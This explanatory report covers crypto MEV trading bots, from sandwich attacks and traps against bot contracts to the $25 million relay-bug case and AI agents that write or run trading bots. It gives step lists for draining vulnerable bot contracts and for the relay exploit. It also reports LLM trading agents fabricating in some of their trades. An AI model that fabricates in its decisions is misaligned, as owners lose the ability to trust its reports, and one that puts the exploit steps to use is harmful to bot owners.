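- **A higher fee when prices are moving quickly.** Arbitrage bots trade most at such times, so they pay more of the fee.
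- **A charge based on the priority fee, known as an MEV tax.** Suppose the pool charges nine times the priority fee. A bot willing to pay $460 to trade first then pays $46 to the block producer and $414 to the pool. This works only where the fee determines the order and bots can't pay for position in some other way.
- **An auction for the first trade in each block.** In the earlier $470 arbitrage, where the best rival could earn $460, the winner would still keep about $10, but the $460 would go to depositors.

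A market maker can also run a pool with its own money and update the price continuously, which leaves arbitrage bots few outdated prices to exploit. These pools, called "proprietary AMMs," emerged on Solana. A February 2026 issue of the newsletter *The MEV Letter* lists a talk about bringing them to Ethereum and similar chains.

None of these designs has visibly reduced what arbitrage bots pay builders on Ethereum. Fees from arbitrage between pools have risen since the start of 2025, and CEX-DEX arbitrage often accounts for half of all priority fees from MEV. These payments should be falling if pools were recovering much of the profit.

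### Encrypted mempools and protocol changes

An encrypted mempool would hide trades from builders as well as bots. The trader encrypts her swap, the block producer fixes its position without being able to read it, and then a group of key holders decrypts it together. A sandwich bot would have to guess what the trade was. Backrunners would have to wait for decryption, which could reduce or delay the user's rebate. Heimbach and colleagues point out that a wallet or trading app could still leak the swap before encrypting it.

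Ethereum doesn't have a built-in encrypted mempool. Developers held a first call on two proposals to add one, UEEM and LUCID, on February 18, 2026. The next day they confirmed a different change, FOCIL, as the main consensus feature of Hegotá, the upgrade planned after Glamsterdam. FOCIL makes censorship harder by letting validators require a block to include certain public transactions, but it doesn't hide trades.

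Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade is behind schedule. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026), it went live on one test network, Sepolia, on October 6, and developers postponed another test from October 26 to December 15. The upgrade will make a builder's payment binding without a relay, but builders will still choose the order of transactions, so it won't remove the bots' opportunities.

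On Solana, several organizations have tried to stop sandwich attacks by withdrawing stake from the validators involved. The Solana Foundation did so in June 2024, Marinade followed in February 2025, and Jito's staking pool removed more validators in October 2025. While Jito's preview of pending transactions was open, half of all attacks occurred in slots led by validators with unusually many attacks. That share fell to 2% after October 2025.

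The bots adapted to the removals by spreading their attacks across slots. In the months before the first removals, 87% of attacks consisted of three transactions in a row. By the end of the study in June 2026, 1% did, and 96% spanned more than one slot. Attacks rose to about 46,000 a day after the first removals and later settled near 20,000.

Victims are now concentrated among the users of a few trading apps. One app, Axiom, has accounted for more than 37% of them since spring 2025, at least 13 times its share of all swaps. Counting only attacks with a single victim roughly halves that ratio. Axiom's users may be attacked more often because they buy riskier tokens, and the data don't show that the app leaks trades. Nearly all the attacked Axiom trades carried a Jito flag against front-running, but the flag only stops another transaction in the same bundle from going first.

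Heimbach and colleagues estimate that sandwich bots on Solana took in $383.4 million from July 2023 to June 2026 and kept $345.2 million after fees, or 90%. At the average of $13.67 per attack, the recent pace of attacks would bring in about $100 million a year, more than the $70 million assumed earlier in the high estimate for Solana. Newer attacks may earn less than average because they take longer.

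Jito's encrypted Block Assembly Marketplace could close more of these openings, but like any encrypted mempool, it can't stop a leak from an app.

### Is the income shrinking or moving?

This evidence could mean either that the money available to bots is disappearing as users protect themselves, or that it is moving to builders, solvers and market makers, many of which run bots of their own. EigenPhi's *Private Order Flows* supports the second reading. It attributes $642.5 million, or 89%, of builders' income to private transactions. Builders pass most of their income on to proposers, so that figure is not their profit.

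Each reading fits some strategies better than others.

| Strategy | What the numbers show | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich attacks on Ethereum | Takings fell about 75% in the year to October 2025 | Mostly stays with traders |
| Sandwich attacks on Solana | Attacks fell from about 46,000 to 20,000 a day | Bots still keep most of what they take |
| Backruns | Auctions can return 90% of the tip | From builders and proposers to users and wallets |
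| Arbitrage between pools | Fees paid to builders have risen since early 2025 | Still to searchers and builders |
| CEX-DEX arbitrage | Between 5% and 45% of Uniswap volume since the start of 2025, depending largely on volatility | Still to a few trading firms; some probably to solvers |
| Liquidations | Searchers on Ethereum kept two thirds before auctions became common | Tips move from builders to lending protocols |

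The case that bots' income is shrinking is strongest for sandwich attacks on Ethereum, but searchers keep very little of the money from those attacks. Even if private routing ended them, searchers would lose about $3 million a year at the margins Coinspeaker reports, or 1% to 3% of the $100 million to $330 million that searchers keep across all chains.

The money that new trading systems redirect from backruns and liquidations comes mainly from builders and validators. Solvers may be taking a good deal of income from CEX-DEX searchers, but the evidence is weakest here because solvers often complete the trade on a centralized exchange, where outsiders can't see the profit.

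A newcomer also has to consider who may take part. Any searcher can connect to MEV Blocker's open feed, whereas Blink requires approval.

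## How much human work keeps a bot running?

The documented bots find and submit trades on their own, often thousands of times a day with nobody watching. People do almost everything else, including choosing the strategy, writing the code, rewriting it when an exchange or a chain changes, protecting the money, and dealing with exchanges and builders.

There is no good measure of how many hours people spend keeping a bot running. Searchers keep their staffing secret, and a blockchain records what a contract did but not who changed the program behind it. The best evidence comes from how long bots stay in use, what their owners have said and what has gone wrong.

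### Which tasks run without people?

Calling a bot "autonomous" can mean that it does any of six jobs itself. The table shows who did each job for jaredfromsubway.eth, the arbitrage bots on Base and Wintermute's CEX-DEX business.

| Task | jaredfromsubway.eth | Arbitrage bots on Base | Wintermute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executing trades | Program | Program | Program |
| Setting trade sizes and bids | Program, though the team used predictive models to pick tokens to hold | Program, often the contract itself | Program, though the firm decided how much to give its builder |
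| Finding strategies | Team, after studying another searcher's code | Owners | Staff |
| Adapting to changes | Team, which deployed a new contract in 2024 | Owners, mostly by launching new contracts | Staff, who moved the firm's trades to Titan in 2025 |
| Guarding funds | Team, whose safety checks failed in June 2026 | Contract cancels losing trades; owners do the rest | Staff |
| Managing money and business ties | Team | Owners | Staff, who also hold the exchange accounts |

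Outsiders can observe only the first row directly. The other entries are based on interviews, visible changes in the bots' behavior, and exchange rules. Some owners may have used AI to write code.

Setting parameters also takes some human work. A formula can give the best size for each trade, but someone has to decide which pools the bot watches, the minimum profit worth pursuing, and how much of its takings it offers to builders.

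### Moving a bot to a new exchange or chain

Wen and colleagues divide a bot into three parts. One collects market data, one plans the trade, and one builds and submits the transactions. Adapting the bot to a new kind of exchange usually requires changes to all three, even when the strategy stays the same.

In a pool with the constant-product formula, the bot needs only the two reserves and the fee to predict a trade. Uniswap v3 is harder because its liquidity varies with the price. Let L be the liquidity at the current price P, where P is the value of the token paid in, measured in the token received. Within one tick, a payment of q with fee f moves the price to P′, where

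√P′ = L√P / (L + (1 − f)q√P),

and the pool pays out

output = L(√P − √P′).

A large trade crosses into other ticks, where liquidity may be higher or lower. The bot has to stop the calculation at each boundary, look up the new liquidity, and continue with the rest of the payment. For an arbitrage through three such pools, it repeats this for every pool and for many possible trade sizes. If its copy of the liquidity data is wrong, the trade can fail and the owner still pays for gas.

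Balancer V2, another exchange, keeps the tokens of all its pools in one contract called the Vault, and many of its pools set prices with a weighted formula. A bot written for Uniswap therefore needs new price calculations and a different instruction format to trade there.

A bot built for Ethereum would miscalculate its costs on Base, which charges one fee for running a transaction and another for posting its data to Ethereum. The bot would also have no public mempool to watch.

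Owners have a reason to hurry, because few bots compete on a new chain at first. Wen and colleagues cite research that found searchers active on zkSync, another layer 2 chain, within a month of its release to developers.

Wen and colleagues had AI agents adapt bots to new exchanges and chains, which gives a rough measure of the work. The adapted programs had an average structural similarity of only 18%, and most of the shared code was in the planning part. A human programmer might have reused more.

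Artemis, a free framework that the investment firm Paradigm released in 2023, provides a structure for collecting data and submitting transactions, but the user still has to supply a profitable strategy.

### What do servers, data and wages cost?

Before risking money on a new strategy, an owner can test it on past trades. The test requires a chain's complete history, which is 3.5 terabytes for Ethereum, 3.9 for Optimism and 9.0 for Base, according to Pahari and colleagues. Owners can store the data themselves or pay a company for access.

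Such costs matter because most bots earn little. Even the mixed arbitrage bots on Base, the most profitable group there, averaged about $320 a month. Assuming a server and data cost $200 a month and a programmer charges $60 an hour, the remaining $120 would pay for two hours of work. An owner with many contracts can spread the cost across them.

Better software can save on fees. Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, studied 4,365 arbitrage bots on Base from June 2025 to February 2026. Bots that planned their route before sending a transaction succeeded in 43% of attempts on average and spent 0.000095 ETH in fees per successful trade, or 29 cents at $3,000 per ETH. Bots that blindly probed many pools succeeded in less than 5% of attempts and spent 76 cents per success.

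Wages are probably the largest expense for a serious team. At an assumed $200,000 a year per person, the combined amount kept in 2023 by the 855 arbitrage contracts that Sarenche and Liu studied would have paid for 44 people. The 11 most profitable high-volume contracts each earned enough for one or two salaries, but most of the 855 earned too little to pay for a day's work. Most of these small contracts must have been side projects, failed experiments or parts of a larger operation.

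### How long does a strategy last?

Many bots on Base stop trading within weeks. Wu and Öz counted 983 active arbitrage bots in the four weeks before Base introduced Flashblocks on July 7, 2025, and 462 in a four-week period soon afterwards. Only 174 appeared in both periods, so 82% of the original bots were no longer active.

Each Flashblocks round lasts a fifth of a second, and the early rounds in a block had little room for transactions that used a lot of gas. This hurt bots that checked dozens of pools in one transaction. Of the 782 bots that had done this, 741 disappeared, 37 continued and four switched to checking only the pools they meant to trade in. Among the 37 that continued, the median number of price checks before a trade fell from 39 to 12, which suggests that their owners had revised the code or its settings.

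Flashblocks wasn't the only cause. The number of blind probers had been falling since mid-June, probably because a boom in tokens linked to AI agents was ending.

Another wave of bots appeared in September 2025, when two new tokens, AVNT and MIRROR, began trading. Wu and Öz found 504 blind probers active over four weeks, 464 of which traded at no other time in the nine-month study. Most of the 504 lasted a week or less. The 464 completed about 400 arbitrages each on average, while the other 40 completed about 10,000 each. Arbitrage opportunities in AVNT continued afterwards, but only 13 of the 504 bots were still trading it.

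Base introduced a minimum fee in December 2025 and raised it 25-fold by February 19, 2026. Blind probers fell from 22% to 8% of active bots, and only three surviving bots changed their method.

Wu and Öz point out that a bot needs different code to change its search method, so some owners may have returned with new contracts. The turnover may therefore overstate how many people gave up, but it also shows that owners rarely kept an old bot competitive by updating it.

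Ethereum bots were easier to keep profitable in the early years. *Flash Boys 2.0* found in 2019 that many ran for years and stayed profitable for long periods, because most opportunities attracted no competing bot.

### Bait tokens and faulty contracts

A bot also needs maintenance because people design traps for it. Blockworks' *Reasoning by analogy* describes one early trap, a token called Salmonella. Its code let the creator trade normally but gave any other buyer only a tenth of the tokens they paid for. It still recorded a full transfer, which deceived sandwich bots that relied on that record.

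Other traps exploit flaws in the bot's own contract. When a bot buys from a Uniswap v3 pool, the pool calls a function in the bot's contract to collect payment. The contract should check that the call comes from a real pool. Some contracts check only that their owner signed the transaction, which allows the following theft:

1. An attacker creates a token and a pool where it appears to offer an easy profit.
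2. The owner's program finds the trade and signs a transaction.
3. The bot's contract starts the trade, which runs the attacker's token code.
4. The token code calls the contract's payment function and requests WETH for the attacker.
5. The contract confirms that its owner signed the transaction, and pays.

*Insecurity Through Obscurity* (Yang, Yaish and colleagues, 2025) found 104 attacks that got past this check and took a total of $2.76 million from 36 bots on Ethereum between July 2021 and April 2025. The largest took 250 ETH, or $636,000. Only three were already publicly known, and the true total is probably higher because the researchers searched for only one pattern.

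Some owners responded by checking that a token's code followed the normal standard. At least one attacker got around this by using ordinary tokens and a backrun service called BackRunMe. Searchers on the service had to send part of their profit as a refund to an address chosen by the user whose transaction they backran. The attacker chose the address of a malicious contract. When the refund arrived, the contract called the bot's payment function and took its tokens.

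Yang and colleagues also built a program to look for such flaws. It flagged 1,046 of 6,554 bot contracts and produced a working attack on 394 of them in a private copy of Ethereum. Those 394 held about $566,000 in vulnerable tokens in June 2025, but would have held $10.6 million if each had been at its highest past balance. The program needed less than 100 seconds for about 90% of the contracts, so an attacker with a similar tool could check thousands of bots without much computing. Scrambled code offered limited protection, since 14 of the 36 bots that attackers had robbed used it.

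A bot can also lose money without an attacker. In June 2026 a software bug made one bot send 167 ETH, worth between $276,000 and $300,000, to an unrelated wallet, according to IBTimes UK's *Ethereum Trading Bot Error Sends $300k to Wrong Wallet* (2026). The operator had to intervene to try to recover the money, sending the recipient an on-chain message that admitted the mistake, asked for most of the ETH back and reportedly offered a reward.

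### How did two brothers take $25 million from sandwich bots?

The largest of these traps led to a criminal trial. In April 2023 Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at MIT, took about $25 million from three traders' sandwich bots in roughly 12 seconds. The main victim, the Israeli trading firm Savannah Technologies, lost $13 million, according to *MIT Brothers Accused of Stealing $25,000,000 in Sophisticated Strategy To Bait Crypto* (Miano, 2025).

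The preparation took months. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*, the brothers studied how the victims' bots traded, set up shell companies and arranged accounts at foreign exchanges. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that they also created more than a dozen validators. Each validator needed a 32 ETH deposit, for a total of more than 400 ETH, or about $750,000 at the time.

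At least one other person knew of the plan, which the group called Omakase. According to Inner City Press (2025), government witness Travis Chen testified that he was told in Madeira not to discuss it with outsiders.

The brothers waited until Ethereum selected one of their validators to propose a block. The scheme then worked like this:

1. The brothers sent eight bait transactions, which appeared to be purchases of thinly traded tokens.
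2. The victims' bots prepared sandwich attacks. They would spend about $25 million on the same tokens and sell them just after the brothers' purchases.
3. A builder put these trades in a block and sent it to a relay called Ultrasound.
4. The brothers' validator signed a false header for the block, with two important fields set to zero. The relay didn't check those fields and released the full contents.
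5. The brothers kept the bots' purchases but replaced their own purchases with sales. The bots had driven up the prices, so the brothers received the bots' money and left them with tokens they couldn't sell.
6. Their validator published the altered block.

*The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives an example from the trial in which a bot swapped $2.3 million in USDC for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25.

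The bots relied on builders and relays to keep their bundles intact, because Ethereum's rules don't guarantee it. Once the brothers could read the block, they could take the bundles apart. The network penalized their validator for its invalid signature, but the penalty was tiny compared with $25 million.

*In Trial for Taking $25M from Eth Sandwich Bots Yakira on Loss* (Lee, 2025) describes the testimony of David Yakira, Savannah's chief executive. Someone woke him to say the firm's wallets were empty. He then wrote to the brothers' wallet and threatened to go to the exchange Coinbase or the authorities. Prosecutors say the brothers refused requests to return the money. Flashbots, which had created MEV-Boost, released a fix for the bug within 24 hours.

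### The trial and the acquittal

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. The trial began in Manhattan in October 2025. The brothers argued that their conduct was fair in an unregulated market and that the alleged victims were doing something similar, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers’ Trial Puts Focus on ‘Wild West of Crypto’* (2025). Defense lawyers asked Yakira whether his firm's sandwich trading was itself acceptable.

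The two sides also disagreed about intent. Judge Jessica Clarke told the jurors that to convict the brothers, they had to find that the brothers acted with a bad purpose, but not that they knew they were breaking the law. Chen had repeatedly told the government that he hadn't thought the plan illegal or even wrong at the time, though he later changed his mind.

The jurors in the "MEV bros" trial still couldn't agree after three days of deliberation. They told the judge that some of them had cried and many hadn't slept, according to DL News' *Jury left sleepless, crying and confused as mistrial declared in ‘MEV bros’*. The judge declared a mistrial in November 2025.

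Prosecutors wanted a second trial, and the defense asked Clarke to acquit. At a hearing in early 2026, James's lawyer argued that the bait transactions included no promise about their order in the block, and that neither Ethereum nor MEV-Boost had terms of service to break. When Clarke asked whether the penalty for the invalid signature worked like a rule, the lawyer called it only a "disincentive". The prosecutor replied that the brothers had designed nearly every step to deceive the bots, and that MEV-Boost was meant to stop validators from changing blocks, according to its specifications.

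Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges on November 16, 2026. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, which is roughly a false statement that could influence the person or system receiving it. She found no false statement in the bait transactions. The header contained one, but it "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient" because the relay never checked the false fields. The money laundering charge also failed because it depended on the fraud.

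Clarke accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost, but found that this didn't amount to fraud. She also noted that the trades took place outside any regulated market with rules against them.

The ruling ended the case, so the brothers won't face a second trial on these charges. It didn't settle whether such schemes are legal. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes Clarke as saying she was not deciding whether the conduct was moral or broke laws the brothers weren't charged under. She also didn't rule on whether the victims' sandwich attacks were lawful or whether the victims could sue.

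Another case could end differently if a relay had checked a false field and released the block because of it, since the misrepresentation might then have been material. Clear terms of use could also matter. But a bot's owner can't count on fraud convictions to deter attackers, and has to find and fix such weaknesses before someone uses them.

### How long have bots run unattended?

Bots are known to have traded without human approval for hours at a time, and have probably done so for months. The team behind jaredfromsubway.eth used its first contract for about 17 months before replacing it. The bot ran untouched for at most that long, and possibly for less, because the team could change the program on its server at any time without leaving a trace on the chain. The same uncertainty applies to the early arbitrage bots that ran for years.

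The largest losses also occurred during unattended trading. Savannah's bots spent millions of dollars before Yakira knew anything was wrong, and nobody stopped jaredfromsubway.eth from trading in the fake market before the theft of June 2026. In both cases the software ran as written, but its developers hadn't anticipated the trap.

Outside experiments with AI, no bot described here is known to have done the other tasks alone, such as finding its own strategy, moving itself to a new kind of exchange or repairing a flaw in its contract. Without someone to do this work, a bot could keep trading only while its market stayed much the same and nobody found a way to rob it. That period lasted a few weeks at most for most blind probers on Base in 2025.

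## Can AI systems build and run such bots today?

AI agents can write working MEV bots and adapt them to new exchanges for less than $60 in model fees. The main test of such bots used past transactions, with no rivals and no tips to pay, so it can't show whether they would make money. Language models have also traded with real money, mostly by betting on prices, and most lost money.

### How EVAGE writes a bot

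Wen and colleagues built EVAGE, a system in which AI agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write the code for a searcher's trading bot. The agents take no part once the bot is running, because a language model responds too slowly to pick each trade.

An orchestrator agent receives a goal and directs three specialist agents. To move a strategy to a new exchange, they work as follows:

1. The collector engineer writes code that finds suitable trades in the chain's records.
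2. The builder writes code that sets the size and order of the bot's own trades.
3. The validator engineer runs the bot on a private copy of the chain, as it stood before those trades.
4. If the bot fails or loses money, the orchestrator sends the error back to the agent responsible.
5. The work ends once the bot has made a profit on at least one past trade.

The reported profits come from the simulator's own record, so an agent can't make them up.

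Splitting the work among agents helped. On 10,000 past blocks, EVAGE's bots earned 31.17 BNB (BNB Chain's currency), while those built by a single agent with the same objectives and simulator earned 3.81 BNB. The single agent's sandwich bot recognized only half as many types of swap as EVAGE's and often planned trades too large to carry out.

EVAGE started with a good deal of human work, although Wen and colleagues call it fully autonomous. The researchers gave it papers describing known strategies, and experts checked the code that reproduced those strategies. The search routine behind its new variants was already in the codebase.

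### What did the agents produce?

The tests covered more than 1.5 million past blocks from each of Ethereum, Base and BNB Chain, from February to August 2025. On Ethereum, the agents reproduced six published strategies and developed variants of five. The variants keep the original sequence of trades and change only how the bot chooses the amount, searching a much wider range than the few fixed amounts the originals try.

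The table adds up the simulated revenue from three kinds of exchange: constant-product pools, Uniswap v3 and Balancer V2.

| Strategy on Ethereum | Original (ETH) | Variant (ETH) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just-in-time liquidity | 49,986 | 51,068 | 1.02 |
| Sandwich that also adds liquidity | 906 | 2,183 | 2.41 |
| Just-in-time liquidity around several trades | 3,247 | 24,797 | 7.64 |
| Backrun in a single pool | 4,814 | 39,650 | 8.24 |
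| Sandwich around several trades | 912 | 14,560 | 15.97 |

The agents also adapted all 11 strategies from constant-product pools to Uniswap v3 and Balancer V2. They moved two strategies to Base and six to BNB Chain, where the slowest move took 2.4 hours. Later moves to the same chain took less work because the agents reused their earlier code.

### Did the better backrun really make 71 ETH?

Wen and colleagues illustrate the backrun variant with a user who sold 615 ETH for USDC, including 369 ETH in one Uniswap v3 pool. The sale lowered that pool's price from about $2,596 to $2,567 per ETH. Both versions of the backrun then bought ETH from the pool. The original spent 238,026 USDC and made a reported 9.80 ETH after gas, while the variant spent 1,904,211 USDC and made 71.32 ETH.

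Most of that profit comes from the exchange rate Wen and colleagues used to value the trade. They converted USDC at a single rate for the whole day, about $2,876 per ETH, 11% above the pool's price before the user's sale. At that rate every purchase looked cheap, so the variant kept buying until the pool's price reached about $2,623, higher than before the sale.

The simulation didn't include selling the ETH anywhere. If the market price was close to the pool's price before the sale, the results look very different.

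| Backrun | USDC spent | ETH bought | Reported profit | Profit at $2,596 per ETH, before gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 238,026 | 92.6 | 9.80 ETH | $2,300 |
| Variant | 1,904,211 | 733.4 | 71.32 ETH | −$400 |
| Close to the best size | 904,000 | 350.2 | – | $4,900 |

On this estimate, the variant loses money and does worse than the original. Some of the eightfold gain in the table of totals may have the same cause. Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that a wider search never earns less than a narrower one, but the proof assumes that the price is right and that the search finds the best size.

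### When the agents chose the wrong method

The second assumption failed in several cases. The variants rely on ternary search, which compares the profit one third and two thirds of the way through a range of sizes, discards the outer third next to the less profitable point, and repeats. This finds the best size only if profit rises to a single peak and then falls.

For sandwiches around several trades, the method raised revenue in constant-product pools from 664 to 14,309 ETH. Revenue barely changed in Uniswap v3 pools, from 244.7 to 245.3 ETH. In these pools, liquidity changes at tick boundaries and the profit curve can have several peaks. On Balancer, the variant often bought too much beforehand, which pushed the price past the victims' slippage limits and cancelled their trades. It found six profitable cases, compared with 100 for the original.

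Just-in-time liquidity around several trades has a different profit curve, which rises with the size of the deposit and then levels off. Where the curve is flat, the search's two test points give almost the same profit, so it often settled on too small a deposit. In constant-product pools, the variant earned 496 ETH, while the original earned 761 ETH because it chose the largest deposit allowed, 20 times the victims' trading volume.

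The stopping rule let the agents finish after one profitable trade, even if their method was poor, which may explain why they left these mistakes in place.

### How do the simulated totals compare with real income?

Wen and colleagues describe their revenue figures as upper bounds. They deducted gas fees but assumed that the bot had unlimited capital, saw each target trade in advance and could place its own trades in any position. They left out rival searchers, payments to builders and network delays.

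At $3,000 per ETH, the backrun variant made $119 million in about seven months. Real searchers took in $28.2 million from backruns on Ethereum in the year to August 2025, according to libMEV, and kept $9.9 million after tips.

The basic sandwich bot made a more believable 5,020 ETH, or $15 million. That is about $26 million a year, well below the $66.5 million that real sandwich bots extracted. But real bots paid 87% of their takings in tips, and at that rate this one would have kept about $2 million of its $15 million.

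Just-in-time liquidity produced the largest total and depended most on unlimited capital. In Uniswap v3 pools, 84% of its profitable trades made less than 0.01 ETH, or $30. The 111 largest required an average of 4,259 ETH each, about $12.8 million. On Base, the simulated bots traded immediately after users whose pending trades a real bot couldn't have seen.

EVAGE therefore automates much of the programming that searchers otherwise do by hand, but the tests leave out the competition that takes most of their revenue. Nobody in the simulation was trying to rob the bot either. (AI systems that look for exploitable bugs in other people's contracts are doing something different from trading.)

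### Can a predictable agent become a target?

Ye and colleagues model an agent that buys ETH on one chain and sells it on another, where the price may change before the tokens arrive. Let p be the price on the first chain, and μ and σ² the expected price and its variance on the second. If λ measures the agent's dislike of risk, the best amount to spend is

x* = p(μ − p) / (λσ²).

Doubling the expected price gap doubles the trade size, while doubling σ cuts it to a quarter. The formula leaves out the trade's own price impact, so it suits only trades that are small relative to the pools.

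Fixed costs set a minimum profitable trade size. With $5.25 in gas and bridge fees, a $5,000 trade between Ethereum and Arbitrum needs a price gap above 0.105%. More than 90% of the gaps that Ye and colleagues measured were smaller. For a $50,000 trade, the gap must exceed only 0.0105%, and it exceeded that in 80% of the ten-second intervals, before pool fees. These shares come from 112 intervals during 28 minutes of one day. The estimates for trades between Arbitrum and Base are better supported, with 954 intervals over five days.

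An agent that follows a fixed rule is also easy to predict. In one simulation, an attacker studied an agent's last 20 trades and tried to guess the time and route of its next trade. A correct guess would let the attacker trade ahead of the agent.

| Randomness in the agent's behavior | Attacker predicts both time and route |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 40% of the maximum | 54% |
| 80% of the maximum | 16% |
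| Maximum | 8% |

Ye and colleagues recommend moderate randomness because a delayed or badly sized trade earns less. They estimated that loss from the model and did not test it on a live chain.

The simulated agent had no language model, so the result applies to any bot with fixed rules. The thieves who robbed jaredfromsubway.eth and Savannah Technologies exploited the same weakness, since they knew how the bots would react to bait.

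### How did language models do in real-money contests?

Alpha Arena, run by the research company Nof1, gives language models real money and publishes their trades. In the first season, from October 18 to November 4, 2025, six models received $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures, which are contracts that track a coin's price and never expire. They could borrow to take positions up to 20 times the money they put in. The trades were bets on whether prices would rise or fall, so the results are only indirect evidence about MEV.

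Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that each model received new prices and account data every two to three minutes, then chose whether to buy, sell, hold or close a position. Nobody intervened in the trading, but Nof1 had chosen the six coins, supplied the technical indicators and refined the instructions over many trial runs. Small changes in the wording of the instructions could change how a model traded.

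Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the results.

| Model | Return | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.32% | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.89% | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.81% | $6,919 |
| Grok 4 | −45.30% | $5,470 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.71% | $4,329 |
| GPT-5 | −62.66% | $3,734 |
| **All six** | **−28.0%** | **$43,173** |

Results changed quickly because the positions were large relative to the accounts. On October 19, Claude had about $10,259 in its account and bought $67,000 of bitcoin futures. Less than 16 hours later the account was up 23%, but Claude finished the season down 31%. A ranking based on one 17-day run per model depends heavily on luck, as Nof1 acknowledges.

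The latest completed season, 1.5, ran from November 20, 2025 to early December. Eight models traded tokens that tracked US technology stocks and the Nasdaq index. Each model traded under four sets of rules, with $10,000 for each set, for a total of 32 runs and $320,000. Only six runs made a profit, and overall the runs lost about a third of the starting money.

Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 12.11% across its four runs. Its best run, in which models could see their rivals' rankings, returned 34.59% on 158 trades. Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same rules. Sina identifies frequent trading, which adds fees, as a major cause of losses in both seasons.

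Season 2 of Alpha Arena hadn't started by late November 2026, so the contest has no results yet for this year's strongest models. In Season 2, Nof1 plans to test models of its own, with web search and more time to reason. Other contests have produced results similar to Alpha Arena's earlier ones. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them, and the median model made money in only two.

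### What happened when thousands of agents traded on-chain?

From February 26 to March 18, 2026, AI agents traded 12 memecoins on Base with real ETH from 3,505 user accounts. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median account ended with 49% of its starting value and that only 16.2% of accounts made a profit.

Users deposited 4,984 ETH, about $10 million at the time, and withdrew 4,589. The total loss was at most 8%, apparently because larger accounts did much better than typical ones. Each swap carried a 2.3% fee, or $460,000 on roughly $20 million of trading, which is more than half the value of the ETH that users didn't withdraw. The rules also eliminated the weakest token from time to time, so the losses partly reflect the design of the market.

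Owners set limits with sliders and could write a strategy, but only the agents chose ordinary trades. Owners who gave specific numerical instructions made a profit about four times as often as the typical owner. Another 87 owners used only the sliders, and 41% of them made a profit. Owners chose how to instruct their agents, so other differences between owners may explain the results.

All the agents used the same Qwen model, and they often acted alike. On March 1, 45% of the active accounts (1,544 agents) bought a token called FEET within one hour. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), an earlier paper on the same project, describes agents inventing trading rules in tests before the launch. During live trading, the share of trades that involved fabrication fell from 13.3% to 6.1% over three weeks.

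In June 2026 the same company, DX Research Group, launched a second system in which several hundred agents traded perpetual futures. Most traded at live prices in simulated $10,000 accounts. Between June 8 and July 26 they lost $217,000, and they would have lost $148,000 even without fees. In mid-August they made money on 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange.

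These agents typically used fivefold leverage in both calm and volatile markets. Forced closures of losing positions accounted for 74% of their gross losses. Setting automatic limits on gains and losses when a trade opened would have reduced their losses, but none of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tested made the agents profitable.

Far more people now have access to trading agents. Robinhood customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for these agents by late September, according to *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026), which does not report how much the agents earned. On September 19 and 20, AI agents repeatedly tried to submit trades on the exchange Quidax, but the trades failed.

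### Do agents with their own tokens profit from trading?

Some AI projects raised money by launching a token. When the token's price rises, its holders gain on paper even if the project's agent never makes a successful trade.

Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined ten prominent projects in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* and found that only three traded with pooled funds. Even when a project published its addresses, they couldn't tell whether a program or a person had started each trade. Developers of ElizaOS, software for building AI agents, told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

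A token could be worth far more than the money its agent managed. The token of ai16z, the best-known trading project, was worth $2.72 billion at its peak in January 2025, while the project's treasury never held more than $23.0 million. By November 30, 2025, the treasury held about $139,000. Another agent, Axelrod, had a token worth $22.7 million at its peak and a treasury that never exceeded $2,244.

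Yu and colleagues calculated that the treasuries of 11 projects on Solana had gained a combined $34.3 million by the end of February 2026. The 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens lost $191.7 million overall. At one project, Truth Terminal, the treasury lost money and token holders gained $24.1 million.

The $34.3 million is weak evidence of trading skill. Yu and colleagues inferred trades from daily balances, so a gift to a treasury counted as a purchase and a transfer out as a sale. The total also includes changes in the value of tokens the treasuries still held, many of them thinly traded.

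### Has an agent paid its own way?

None of these studies reports an agent that covered its model, server and gas costs from trading profits. Ye and colleagues count more than 140 million on-chain payments from AI agents by early 2026, worth $43 million in total, or about 31 cents each. But those figures measure spending, and the money may have come from the agents' owners.

Model costs alone can be a serious obstacle for an agent that calls a model for every decision. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 trading situations with several models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, but the whole set cost $203.61 with Claude Fable 5 and $8.25 with Qwen3.7-Plus. The table applies those prices to an agent with $10,000 that makes a decision every 15 minutes.

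| | Claude Fable 5 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per decision | $0.49 | $0.02 |
| Cost per day | $47 | $1.90 |
| Annual return needed to pay for the model | 171% | 7% |

A bot written by EVAGE avoids this expense because it trades without a language model. Its owner pays for the model only when the code needs to change.

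## Would a more intelligent AI beat the established bots?

A more intelligent AI would probably beat the established bots at finding neglected trades and adapting to new markets. It could also win more of the crowded trades, but it would have to pay most of that income to builders and validators. How much it kept overall would depend on whether its rivals could use the same AI.

Nobody has published a live contest between a leading AI model and the leading searchers, so the best guide is how searchers win today.

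### Which parts of a searcher's advantage does intelligence improve?

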